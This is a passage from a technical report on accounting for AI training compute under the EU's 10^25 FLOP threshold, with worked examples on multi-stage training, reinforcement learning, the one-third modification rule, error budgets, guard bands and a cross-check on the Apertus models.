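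The main argument for counting repeated steps is that an outsider can check executed compute more easily than retained compute, because chip-hours, hardware counters and power meters all include those steps. An exemption would also give developers a reason to describe abandoned branches as failures. And steps discarded after a loss spike may have shown the engineers which data to skip or which settings to change, so they weren't entirely wasted.

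The argument for excluding repeated compute is strong after an ordinary crash, because counting both attempts would count the same learning twice. It is weaker after a rollback in which engineers changed the data or settings. A rule could reasonably exclude a repeat only if the records show the crash, the checkpoint the next job loaded, and unchanged settings. Until the Commission adds an exception, a provider near the EU threshold would be safer using executed compute to decide whether to notify, and stating the retained total alongside it.

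## Continued pretraining and training in several stages

A new stage of training starts from a checkpoint, as a job does when it resumes after a crash, but the data or the method changes, and sometimes a different company does the training. When a provider builds a model from existing weights, the European Commission includes the compute used to train those weights. A cumulative total therefore has to include every stage since the weights were randomly initialized.

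### Summing over a model's ancestors

Suppose the developer of the example run has no larger in-house model this time and builds on its base model in three steps. First, the base model generates 1.5 trillion tokens of text, which the developer keeps private. Second, in continued pretraining, the developer resumes the same kind of training from the finished base checkpoint on 3 trillion tokens, half of them the text just generated. Third, in reinforcement learning, the model generates 1 trillion tokens of answers and trains on all of them.

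| Stage | Weights it loads | Formula | FLOP | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining, 12 trillion tokens | None | 6PD | 7.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Text generation, 1.5 trillion tokens | Base | 2PD | 0.3 × 10^24 | 7.5 × 10^24 |
| Continued pretraining, 3 trillion tokens | Base | 6PD | 1.8 × 10^24 | 9.3 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning, 1 trillion tokens | Continued pretraining | 2PD + 6PD | 0.8 × 10^24 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

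The total is just above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Without the text generation it would be 9.8 × 10^24, just below. The result therefore depends on whether the rule counts private synthetic data, as the Commission does, or excludes it because it can be reused, as Erben and colleagues recommend. But the fuller formula, which added 4.7 per cent to the base run for attention and the vocabulary, would put the total above the threshold with or without the text generation.

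This model's weights have a simple history, with each training stage following from the one before. Other models have more than one parent. A team may train two branches from the same checkpoint and then merge them by averaging their weights. The history is then a graph, in which each stage has a link to every stage whose weights it loaded. A model's ancestors are all the stages that someone following these links back from the released weights would come to. Its total is

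C(model) = sum of C(stage) over the final stage and all its ancestors, counting each stage once.

People often get this wrong by adding up the totals of the parents. Say the developer trains one copy of the base model on 2 trillion tokens of code, trains another on 2 trillion tokens of mathematics, and averages the two. Each branch adds 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, so each has a total of 8.4 × 10^24. Adding those totals gives 1.68 × 10^25, but this counts the base model twice. The correct total is

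7.2 + 1.2 + 1.2 = 9.6 (× 10^24 FLOP),

which is below the EU threshold. The error grows with each merge. If the developer split the merged model into two more branches and merged those, adding the parents' totals would count the base model four times.

Averaging several checkpoints from a single run can cause the same mistake. Erben and colleagues describe such averaging as common practice in frontier development, and they count only the compute that each checkpoint adds to the previous one. If the developer averages the base run's checkpoints at 10, 11 and 12 trillion tokens, adding their totals gives 1.98 × 10^25 FLOP, but the machines performed only 7.2 × 10^24.

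Incomplete metadata can cause the opposite error. If a checkpoint's record has room for only one parent, the total for the merged model drops to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP because one branch is missing. The record also needs the step at which a branch began. A branch that started from the base run after 9 trillion tokens inherits 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, while one from the finished model inherits 7.2 × 10^24.

Some stages pass on data instead of weights. Under the Commission's rules, when a model trains on private text generated by another model, its total includes the compute used to generate the text but not the compute used to train the model that generated it. The graph therefore needs separate links for weights and data. In the example, the base model supplies both the weights and the text, so its training compute enters the total once, through the weights.

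The annex exempts the training of a parent model used in distillation "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". A provider whose model learned from its own outputs might argue that this also exempts the model's base training. That would conflict with the annex's rule that any compute directly contributing to parameter updates counts, so it is safer to read the exemption as applying only to data links.

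The rule on inherited weights applies however few weights a model inherits. Suppose a developer copies only the embedding tables from the example's base model and starts the new model's other weights at random. The tables hold about 1.3 billion of the base model's 100 billion parameters. Under a literal reading of the annex, all 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP of the old model's training count toward the new total, even though the new model inherits hardly any of the old one's abilities. The developer could avoid this by training new tables from scratch, which would take little extra compute.

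Models that work together without sharing weights have separate training compute totals. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a chat model and a safety filter that were not trained together. Erben and colleagues take the same view of systems that send each request to one of several models. But if a developer trains an image model separately and then joins it to a language model, Erben and colleagues would add the two totals.

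### Generating answers and learning from them

The model rarely learns from everything it writes during reinforcement learning, so generation and learning need separate token counts. With G for the tokens generated and L for the tokens learned from, counting repeats,

C = 2PG + 6PL.

Generating a token takes only a forward pass, while training on one also takes a backward pass. In the example, G and L are equal, so the stage takes 8 operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

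If the developer threw away three answers out of four, the model would have to write 4 trillion tokens to learn from 1 trillion. Generation would then take 8 × 10^23 FLOP and learning 6 × 10^23, totaling 1.4 × 10^24. A developer that kept every answer but trained on the full set twice would also use 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, because the second pass doubles the learning compute without requiring more generation.

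Other models may also need to process the answers. A reward model that scores them adds two operations for each of its parameters per token. If it were as large as the main model, it would raise the example's stage from 8 × 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP. The Commission exempts the training of reward models but doesn't mention the compute used to run them. That compute probably counts under its general rule, which covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities.

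The total for Tülu 405B's preference training comes from a similar sum. Erben and colleagues count six operations per parameter per token for the trained model and two for the reference copy, over about 150 million tokens:

8 × 405 × 10^9 × 150 × 10^6 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

When answers are long, the compute estimate needs a correction for attention, which would add 27 per cent to the example's reinforcement learning compute at an average passage length of about 32,000 tokens. Fine-tuning takes 6PD if the developer adjusts all the weights, but many teams freeze the model and train a small set of added weights, which takes about 4PD.

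### Why generation and learning use different machines

A model writes an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. At every step, the chips read the model's weights from memory to add one token to each answer in progress, so they spend much of their time moving data and reach only a small share of their peak speed. Learning from a finished answer is more efficient, because the chips can process all its tokens at once.

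The two tasks also need different networks. Chips that update the same weights must exchange results at every step, so they need fast connections, but separate machines can generate separate answers. Erben and colleagues note that companies can spread inference over smaller sites in different places. Developers therefore often run generation on separate machines, which may be of a different type or in a different building.

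Suppose the example's developer used H100s and, as Reflection AI did with Beam, had 80 per cent of the chips generate answers while the rest handled learning, with both groups running for the same time. Generation accounts for a quarter of the operations, a third as many as learning, but uses four times as many chips, so its utilisation would be one-twelfth that of learning. If the learning chips ran at 36 per cent of peak, the generating chips would run at 3 per cent. The stage would take about 470,000 chip-hours of learning and 1.87 million of generation.

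Applying 40 per cent utilisation to all 2.34 million chip-hours would give 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the true figure. Omitting the generation machines would leave only the 6 × 10^23 FLOP of learning. The model's total would then be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the developer would wrongly conclude that it had no duty to notify.

The generation machines are easy to miss because their jobs save text instead of checkpoints, so tracing checkpoints back from the released model leads only to the learning jobs. To find the generation jobs, the developer should log the run identifier and the version of the weights with every batch of answers.

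Sometimes training data is generated on another company's machines. UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, contains answers from 17 models, many of them closed models whose developers have not published their compute. The dataset is public, so the Commission would not count the compute used to generate it. A developer that buys private text from a closed model has to estimate that compute, because it knows how many tokens it bought but not how many parameters the model has. A high guess at the parameter count may be enough, since even with a trillion active parameters, generating 100 billion tokens takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2 per cent of the EU threshold.

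### How large the later stages have become

The later stages of training added little to the total compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of the 3.8 × 10^25 for pretraining. They assumed 9,000 steps, each with 16,000 examples of 1,000 tokens. The number of examples per step is a guess carried over from pretraining, and fine-tuning batches are usually much smaller, so the true share was probably lower.

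DeepSeek-R1 was the first well-documented exception. Erben and colleagues estimate that its later training used about 20 per cent of the total compute budget, or a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Epoch AI's estimate for the related R1-Zero is one-fifth of pretraining compute. For a base model of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, later training would add 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at Erben and colleagues' ratio and 1.4 × 10^24 at Epoch AI's.

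Outsiders can only estimate how much compute OpenAI used for the reasoning training of o1, an early reasoning model. Epoch AI thinks it was probably less than 10 per cent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, which Epoch assumes was the base model. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, o1 scored 77 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Part of that gain came from letting o1 think for longer when it answered, which does not add to training compute.

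Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training had grown about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It thought reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. Growth at that pace can't last long. If reasoning training starts at 10 per cent of pretraining compute, one tenfold increase makes the two equal, and another would require ten times as much compute as pretraining.

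There is little public evidence about the later stages of training. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models to have shared detailed information on how it divided its compute. Reflection AI's 2026 report on Beam gives more detail than most about how its reinforcement learning worked, but an outsider can't calculate how many operations each group of chips performed from the split it describes alone.

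Even the older figures affect how a developer should account for compute. If fine-tuning uses 1 per cent as much compute as pretraining, it matters only for a model just below the threshold. At 20 per cent, it can take a base model of 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP past 10^25. If a later stage uses as much compute as pretraining, any base model above 5 × 10^24 FLOP will cross the threshold.

### When a modified model counts as a new one

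The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model from the start of the large pretraining run as part of one lifecycle, whether it happens before or after release. Throughout that lifecycle, the provider has to keep one set of documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk.

A new version number therefore doesn't restart the count. If the example's developer released its model after continued pretraining, at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and added the reinforcement learning six months later, the total would still pass the threshold. The Commission would probably count the later stage because it expects providers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, though the developer might object that recital 111 of the AI Act refers to methods that enhance a model "prior to deployment".

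The correct total is less clear when one model has several descendants. Suppose a provider trains a coding version and a chat version from the 9.3 × 10^24 checkpoint, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP for each. Each version has a total of 9.8 × 10^24, but compute across the whole lifecycle is 1.03 × 10^25. The annex counts compute that contributed to a model's capabilities, and the coding version gained nothing from the chat version's training. Separate totals therefore seem right, although the Commission treats both versions as the same model for other purposes.

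It is similarly unclear whether a second run as large as the first continues the old model's lifecycle or begins a new one. The compute total is the same either way, because the second run starts from the old weights, but a new model would need its own documentation.

Shrinking a model doesn't reduce its total training compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that smaller variants remain general-purpose models if the larger model they came from was one. That makes sense when the provider has removed layers or stored the weights at lower precision, since the small model still uses the large one's weights. A distilled student that started from random weights is harder to classify. If its own training used 3 × 10^22 FLOP, it would fall below the Commission's 10^23 criterion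 as a separate model, but not as part of its teacher's lifecycle.

### The one-third rule for other companies

Under the European Commission's threshold, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider when the modification uses a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a fraction rather than a fixed figure because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute in a larger model. If the company trains all the weights of a dense model, the number of parameters cancels out, so the threshold is a third of the original number of training tokens. For the example's base model, the threshold is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 4 trillion tokens of further training.

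A modifier that doesn't know the original's compute, and can't estimate it, uses a fixed figure.

| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| Training compute known or possible to estimate | One-third of that compute |
| Unknown compute, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Unknown compute, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP |

The fixed fallback figures can be far stricter than a third of the original model's actual training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the higher fallback. A company that modified the example's base model without knowing its training compute would reach the lower fallback after only 56 billion tokens. Companies that modify models therefore have good reason to ask the original provider for the compute total.

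In most cases, a modifier that passes the threshold takes on limited duties. It must document its own changes and the data it used for them, but it doesn't have to redo the original provider's work. If the original model had systemic risk, however, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties.

The rule seems to leave a gap for models that cross 10^25 FLOP when a second company trains them further. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.9 × 10^24. The modified model has a total of 1.19 × 10^25, but the second company used only 32 per cent of the original compute, so it isn't the provider under the one-third criterion. The first company isn't responsible for training that another company did on its own behalf, so apparently neither has to notify. If the second company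 had used 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, it would become the provider, count the first company's compute toward its total, and have to notify.

Erben and colleagues suggest a different rule for such cases that would close the gap by requiring notification once the original training and the later work together are reasonably certain to exceed the threshold. The Commission also has some room to act under its present rule, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model. The Commission doesn't say whether a company that modifies a model several times should add up the compute.

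It is also debatable whether the Commission's narrower measure for models without systemic risk includes the compute used to generate answers during reinforcement learning. If a company trained the example's base model on 3.2 trillion tokens of the model's own answers, training on them would take 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP and generating them would take 6 × 10^23. The training alone would be below the 2.4 × 10^24 threshold, but the total would be above it.

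It isn't always clear who modified a model. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online interface without giving them the weights. The Commission decides such cases individually and says that control of the weights may be an important factor. This suggests that the original provider counts as the modifier, in which case it would have to add its customers' fine-tuning to its own records.

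### Reporting variants

The Frontier Model Forum wants to limit the number of reports. If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would have the developer report only the best one in each fixed period, such as six months. The developer could choose the best variant by benchmark scores or by its own overall evaluation. The Forum argues that fully assessing every variant would be very expensive and add little information. Developers could still choose to report on other variants, such as a widely used one.

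This would save work on assessments but hardly any on accounting, because the developer still has to total the compute for every variant to know which ones exceed the threshold. The best variant also may not be the one trained with the most compute. A developer might report a general model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and leave out a biology model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP that scores worse on most tests. A regulator might well care more about the biology model, so it would be useful to add a list of all variants and their totals to the single report.

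### Forecasting a crossing before a stage starts

Before approving a new stage, a developer can work out how much room is left. If K is the total so far and T the threshold,

tokens left = (T − K) / operations per token,

where the number of operations per token is 6P for continued pretraining and 8P for reinforcement learning in which the model learns once from everything it writes. After continued pretraining, the example model is at 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That leaves 7 × 10^23, enough for 875 billion tokens of reinforcement learning. A plan for a trillion tokens will cross the threshold, so the developer has to notify when it adopts the plan.

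Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast than pretraining because nobody fixes the number of tokens in advance, and answers often get longer as a model learns to reason. Suppose the developer plans for 100 million answers averaging 8,000 tokens. The final total would be 9.94 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold. If the average rose to 10,000 tokens, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25. The total would reach the threshold at an average of 8,750 tokens. Because the average can change, the developer should forecast a range of lengths and track the average during the run.

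The European Commission ties the duty to notify to whether a provider can "reasonably foresee" that a crossing is "reasonably likely", but it doesn't give a probability. Erben and colleagues ask for a clearer standard. They identify six points in development, from infrastructure planning (up to a year ahead) to the end of training, and recommend notification when the company commits its resources to the final pretraining run. By then it has tested the design in small experiments and settled the configuration. Their table places this point between a few days and two weeks before training begins, although their summary also mentions one to three weeks and three to four weeks.

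Later stages give less warning, because the architecture already exists and the team may need fewer experiments. They can also be short. On 8,192 chips, the example's 2.34 million chip-hours of reinforcement learning would take about 12 days, so the stage could finish before the two-week notification period ended. The simplest safeguard is to require an updated compute total before anyone can reserve chips for a new stage.

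Some developers may move to continuous training, in which they keep updating a model without separate runs. If the example's developer adopted a schedule of 2 × 10^23 FLOP a month after continued pretraining, it would cross the threshold in the fourth month. Erben and colleagues would require notification when a provider commits to a schedule that will cross the threshold within a set period. The Commission has not set such a period, but a provider that can calculate the month in which it will cross would struggle to argue that it didn't foresee doing so.

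### When a parent's compute is unknown

A company can use the one-third rule's fallback figures to decide whether it has become a provider, but not to work out how much compute to add to its own total for the weights it inherited. It should estimate that compute, starting with the parent model's number of active parameters and training tokens, which developers of open models often publish. It should also check that the published figures cover the parent's whole history, because a model card that lists 2 trillion tokens may describe only the continued pretraining of a third company's model.

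Published chip-hours are a weaker basis for estimating training compute. In one example, the European Commission takes a language model with 1 billion parameters and 370,000 H100-hours of training, assumes 50 per cent utilisation, and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the 6PD formula, that would require about 110 trillion tokens, three times the largest number for any other model in the annex. The chips probably ran at a much lower utilisation, or the hours included other work. Estimates from chip-hours are more likely to be too high than too low.

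If the number of tokens used to train the parent is unknown, the company can calculate how many it would take to cross the threshold. Suppose the company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a dense model with 30 billion parameters. The total would exceed 10^25 only if training the parent took more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require more than 44 trillion tokens. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion, so the company can't rule out a crossing from the parent's size alone. A parent with 15 billion parameters would need 89 trillion tokens, which is very unlikely.

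If a model has two parents of uncertain origin, the company may not know whether they share a base model. Adding the parents' compute totals gives an upper limit, because the sum counts any shared base twice. If that limit is below the threshold, the company doesn't need to investigate further. Otherwise, it should ask the parents' developers where their weights came from. It can notify the Commission while it waits for an answer, because the Commission accepts approximate totals.

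## How large the error is and how to compare a total with a threshold

The European Commission lets a provider estimate training compute by any method, as long as the provider judges the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. One reason for the margin is that providers often have to estimate before training is complete. They must also document their assumptions and the resulting uncertainty, so they need to know which errors the total could contain, how large those errors are, and whether they raise or lower it.

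### An error budget for a developer's own total

An error budget lists every source of error with its size. The one below is for a hardware-based count. The second column shows how each mistake changed the total in earlier examples. The last two columns give invented but plausible figures for the error that remains, as a share of the reported total, after a careful developer has corrected the mistake as well as its records allow.

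| Source of error | Effect if uncorrected | True total may be lower by | True total may be higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed: wrong maximum clock | −8% | 1% | 1% |
| Utilisation: "GPU utilisation" used for U | +125% | 2% | 2% |
| Number format: BF16 peak used for a run half in FP8 | −33% | 3% | 3% |
| Recomputation: full forward pass repeated | +33% | 4% | 0 |
| Missing telemetry: a tenth of readings are false zeros | −10% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
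| Wrong labels: one large job unlabelled | −21% | 0 | 5% |
| Repeated steps: failures every 4 hours | +7% | 2% | 0 |
| Omitted stages: 5 trillion tokens unlisted | −29% | 0 | 3% |

Five of the eight mistakes make the total too low, which is the dangerous direction for a developer just below a threshold.

Two large mistakes can also hide each other. A developer that uses the BF16 peak for a run half in FP8, and forgets to correct for full recomputation, gets

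0.67 × 1.33 ≈ 0.89

of the true total. An error of 11 per cent looks harmless. If the developer then corrects for recomputation alone, the total falls to 33 per cent below the truth, so a correction can make a total worse.

Some developers may prefer to deliberately overestimate. When programs with different number formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed of the smallest format for all of them. This protects against missing a threshold crossing but can greatly overstate the total. If the example run used only BF16 and shared its chips with a small FP8 program, its total would double from 7.2 × 10^24 to 1.44 × 10^25 FLOP.

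### Which errors cancel

Random errors vary from job to job, so they partly cancel in a sum. In NVIDIA's comparison of 608 jobs, the two measures of utilisation differed by about a quarter on a typical job, yet their averages over all the jobs were almost the same. The example run, with a failure every 4 hours, consists of about 165 jobs. If each had an independent error of 25 per cent, the error in the total would be only about

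25% / √165 ≈ 2%.

Systematic errors affect every job in the same way, so they don't shrink as the number of jobs grows. The 608 jobs belonged to 26 people working on different models, but the jobs in one training run usually share the same code and settings. A wrong formula or peak speed would distort the estimates for all 165 of them. The fact that errors cancel across a company's whole fleet is weak evidence that they cancel within a run.

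Summarising the logs can introduce a systematic error. Erben and colleagues point out that a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every 30 minutes, which makes individual chip logs unwieldy. They suggest that regulators accept the average number of chips, the average utilisation and the total running time. Suppose, however, that a run spends half its time on 8,192 chips at 30 per cent utilisation and half on 4,096 chips at 45 per cent. Multiplying the averages overstates the total by 7 per cent, because utilisation was lower on the larger cluster. The developer should therefore add up the compute from each job before summarising.

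To combine independent random errors, one squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. In the budget above, the errors in utilisation and missing telemetry are mostly random, and together they come to

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5%.

Doubling this gives 5 per cent, which covers about 95 per cent of cases. The systematic errors that could make the total too low add up to 1 + 3 + 5 + 3 = 12 per cent if they all go the same way. The true total could therefore be 17 per cent above the reported one.

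Treating all the errors as independent would give about 8 per cent instead of 17. The real figure is probably between the two, because some of the errors are related and others aren't. A wrong peak speed is unrelated to a missing label, but unlabelled jobs and omitted stages often both happen because nobody recorded the work, so a developer can't expect those two errors to cancel. Near a threshold, 17 per cent is the safer figure.

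Switching to an architecture-based count would not remove the two largest items on the dangerous side, unlabelled jobs and omitted stages.

### Two counts and their average

Erben and colleagues compared architecture-based and hardware-based counts for 23 models from Epoch AI's database. The two counts differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. The R², a 0-to-1 measure of how closely one set of figures follows the other, was 0.897.

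When models range from very small to very large, two counts can have a high R² and still differ by a factor of two on any one model. The standard deviation is a better guide to the error on a single model. If each ratio is the larger count divided by the smaller, ratios that average 1.4 and never exceed 2 can't have a standard deviation above about 0.5. The reported standard deviation is higher than that, so at least one model must have differed by more than a factor of two, although Erben and colleagues elsewhere cite two as the maximum.

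Their proposal is to have providers report both counts and to compare the geometric mean with the threshold. If the lower count is *a* and the higher is 1.4*a*, the mean is

√(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a,

which is within about 20 per cent of both. This figure is also their basis for exempting minor techniques below 20 per cent in total from detailed tracking.

However, 1.18 is the distance from the average to the two counts, and the true total may be somewhere else. Take two versions of the example run, each with an architecture-based count of 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP:

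| Cause of the gap | Hardware-based count | Geometric mean | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recomputation and 5% padding | 1.01 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| An unlisted stage of 5 trillion tokens | 1.02 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^24 | 1.02 × 10^25 |

In both versions the two counts differ by a factor of 1.4, the average gap in the 23-model comparison. Their mean is 18 per cent too high in the first version and 16 per cent too low in the second, where it wrongly puts a model below the EU threshold. To tell the two versions apart, someone has to check the recomputation setting and look for unlisted jobs. Those checks show which count is right, so the mean is no longer needed. A developer that can't explain the gap should compare the larger count with the threshold.

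The 20 per cent exemption has a similar flaw. It treats omitted work like measurement noise, which can raise or lower a total, but omitting work always lowers it.

It is also unclear which average to use. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean, while its annex recommends the harmonic mean, 2*ab* / (*a* + *b*), which is lower whenever the counts differ. For counts of 7.2 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the geometric mean is 1.004 × 10^25 and the harmonic mean is 9.5 × 10^24. A provider with those counts would have to notify only under the geometric mean.

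The comparison may exaggerate the gap a developer would find in its own records, because outsiders often have to assume a model's utilisation and sometimes its number format. In Epoch AI's example of MedBERT, a medical language model, unreported arithmetic settings could change the estimate by a factor of 4. Epoch AI labels its estimates by how far off they might be, and each label stands for a 90 per cent confidence interval.

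| Epoch AI's label | Interval | Estimate needed to rule out 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | Below 3.3 × 10^24 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | Below 10^24 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | Below 3.2 × 10^23 |

A developer with working counters and a correct formula can do far better. On NVIDIA's 6,144-chip run, for example, the two measures of utilisation differed by less than one percentage point on average. But the developers of all 23 models published enough detail for both counts, so the gap could well be larger for models with several stages and less complete records.

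### What the published tolerances cover

The Frontier Model Forum's tolerance of 5 per cent applies to something narrower than the Commission's 30 per cent. It covers simplifications in the formula, such as ignoring normalisation layers or the small networks that choose between experts. A developer could meet it and still leave out a stage that made up 29 per cent of the total.

6PD doesn't always meet even the Forum's narrow tolerance. For Llama 3.1 405B, it gives a total about 6 per cent below the detailed count, which is outside that tolerance but only about a fifth of the error the Commission allows.

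The European Commission's tolerance applies to all errors combined, so one large error can use up most of it. Full recomputation raises a hardware-based count from 6PD to 8PD, an excess of 25 per cent of the reported figure. Padding of 5 per cent raises the excess to almost 29 per cent and leaves hardly any room for other errors. A provider that chooses to include recomputation won't miss a threshold crossing, because its total is too high.

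But a total that is too high can mislead companies that modify the model. If the example developer reported 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP for its base model instead of 7.2 × 10^24, the one-third threshold for these companies would rise from 2.4 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24, and some would wrongly conclude that they had no duties.

### Where a guard band should start

A guard band is a margin below a threshold within which a developer reviews its total before relying on it. The Commission's tolerance gives a natural width. If the true total may exceed the reported total R by 30 per cent, the developer can rule out a crossing only when

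1.3 × R < 10^25, so R < 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

On the other side, the true total is certain to be above the threshold only when 0.7 × R exceeds 10^25, meaning R is above 1.43 × 10^25. Between those figures, the reported number alone can't show whether the true total is above the threshold. These figures assume that the margin is a share of the reported figure. If it were 30 per cent of the true total, the guard band would have to start at 7.0 × 10^24.

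The European Commission's annex doesn't require a provider to add the margin before comparing its estimate with the threshold. A provider could report 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that actually took 1.1 × 10^25 and still be within the tolerance. The annex doesn't say whether such a provider has broken the duty to notify. Article 51(2) refers to the computation used, so treating the tolerance as a defence would be risky.

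The table applies the 30 per cent margin and the 17 per cent from the error budget to the example model's running total. All figures are in units of 10^24 FLOP.

| After this stage | Reported total | Highest true total, 30% margin | Highest true total, 17% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base pretraining | 7.2 | 9.4 | 8.4 |
| Text generation | 7.5 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Continued pretraining | 9.3 | 12.1 | 10.9 |
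| Reinforcement learning | 10.1 | 13.1 | 11.8 |

The first two stages stay outside the guard band with either margin. Continued pretraining enters the wider band after about 320 billion of its 3 trillion tokens. The developer knows the planned number of tokens beforehand, so it should do the review before the stage starts.

A single error percentage for the whole total is crude, because the developer knows some stages better than others. Suppose it has checked the token logs and job labels for everything up to continued pretraining, and is confident that no more than 6 per cent is missing. The true total is then at most 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer can rule out a crossing by the end of that stage. It can't rule one out for the planned reinforcement learning, where the central forecast is already over the threshold.

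For a company that modifies someone else's model, the threshold is itself an estimate. Its own compute may be 30 per cent higher than reported and the original model's 30 per cent lower. The true ratio could then be as much as

1.3 / 0.7 ≈ 1.86

times the reported one. To rule out passing one-third, the company would have to stay below 18 per cent of the original's reported compute. For the example's base model, that is about 2.2 trillion tokens of further training instead of 4 trillion. In practice the band can usually be narrower. If both companies use 6PD for the same dense model, any error in the number of parameters cancels.

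### Missed reviews and needless ones

A wider guard band catches more models that are really above the threshold, but it also leads to more reviews of models that aren't. Suppose a developer's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the reported total.

| Reported total (FLOP) | Chance that the true total exceeds 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 7.7 × 10^24 | 0.1% |
| 8.6 × 10^24 | 5% |
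| 9.3 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 10^25 | 50% |

If missing a crossing is 20 times as bad as a needless review, a review is worthwhile when the chance of a crossing is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent. The guard band should then start at about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Starting at 7.7 × 10^24 would make sense only if a missed crossing were more than 700 times as bad as a needless review. With errors this small, the Commission's 30 per cent is a very cautious basis for a guard band.

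The calculation is only as reliable as the assumed spread, though, and few developers can measure theirs. Systematic errors don't follow a simple distribution, and the compute from one omitted stage can exceed the whole margin. A developer that hasn't traced its checkpoints and unlabelled jobs has good reason to use the wider band.

A sensible arrangement is to start an internal review when the total enters the guard band, and to notify the Commission if the review can't rule out a crossing. The review can start early because it may take a few engineers only several days to compare the two counts and account for the largest unlabelled jobs, a small effort compared with the consequences of a fine or an unassessed model. Notification brings the full set of duties for models with systemic risk, and every additional notice takes up the regulator's time. Erben and colleagues projected how many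 models would pass 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, and their estimates ranged from 25 to 2,007. At the upper end, the Commission would struggle to deal even with the models above the threshold.

### A cross-check on Apertus

Apertus, a family of open language models from Swiss public research institutions, offers a rare chance to try these methods on a real model near the threshold. *Apertus* (2025) reports that pretraining the 70-billion-parameter model used 15 trillion tokens, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP and about 6 million GPU-hours.

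The short formula gives

6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

about 7 per cent below the published total. Attention and the rounding of the parameter count probably explain most of the gap.

The hardware-based count uses the peak speed of the GPUs in the Alps supercomputer, where the team trained the model. Each GPU has a BF16 peak of about 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. At that speed, 6 million GPU-hours would yield 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the published total implies a utilisation of about 32 per cent. An outsider who had only the GPU-hours would have to guess the utilisation.

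| Assumed utilisation | Hardware-based count (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 40% | 8.5 × 10^24 |
| 50% | 1.07 × 10^25 |

All three values are within the range that Epoch AI considers typical, and the Commission uses 50 per cent in its worked examples. At 50 per cent, the model's count would be above the EU threshold, although the published count is a third below it. The geometric mean of the two counts would be 8.5 × 10^24, which is inside the wider guard band.

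The GPU-hours omit reserved time lost to failures, loading and downtime, so the team calls the figure an underestimate. Applying 50 per cent to the complete reservations would overstate the total by even more.

*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes continued pretraining of the model on another 2 trillion tokens of text, images and audio. By the short formula, this adds 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP and brings the total to 7.6 × 10^24, just below the start of the wider guard band. About 270 billion more tokens would bring the total to that point. The team also extended the model's context to 262,144 tokens and added fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and preference training, so the full total may already be in the band.

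The GPU-hours for the new stages fit the formula less well. Xu and colleagues report 1.5 million logged GPU-hours for the 70-billion-parameter model, with some phases missing from the log. At 32 per cent utilisation, that is 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure from the formula. The later stages could account for part of the difference, especially if they included answer generation, which uses the chips inefficiently. Counting all 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP brings the model's total to only 8.4 × 10^24. The total would pass 10^25 only if utilisation during the logged hours were above 61 per cent.

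The whole project had an allocation of 9 million GPU-hours, which leaves 7.5 million outside that log. Training the smaller model, which has 8 billion parameters, would account for little of this. The team reached 5,474 tokens per second per GPU in the first multimodal stage, a speed possible only with the smaller model. At that rate, training it on its 4 trillion new tokens would take about 200,000 GPU-hours. The team may have used the rest for experiments, evaluations and data processing, or may never have used it.

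There is no sign that a large share of those hours went into the 70-billion-parameter model. But about 1.4 million of them, at 32 per cent utilisation, would raise its total from 8.4 × 10^24 to the EU threshold. An auditor could settle this by checking which checkpoints those jobs loaded and what data they produced.
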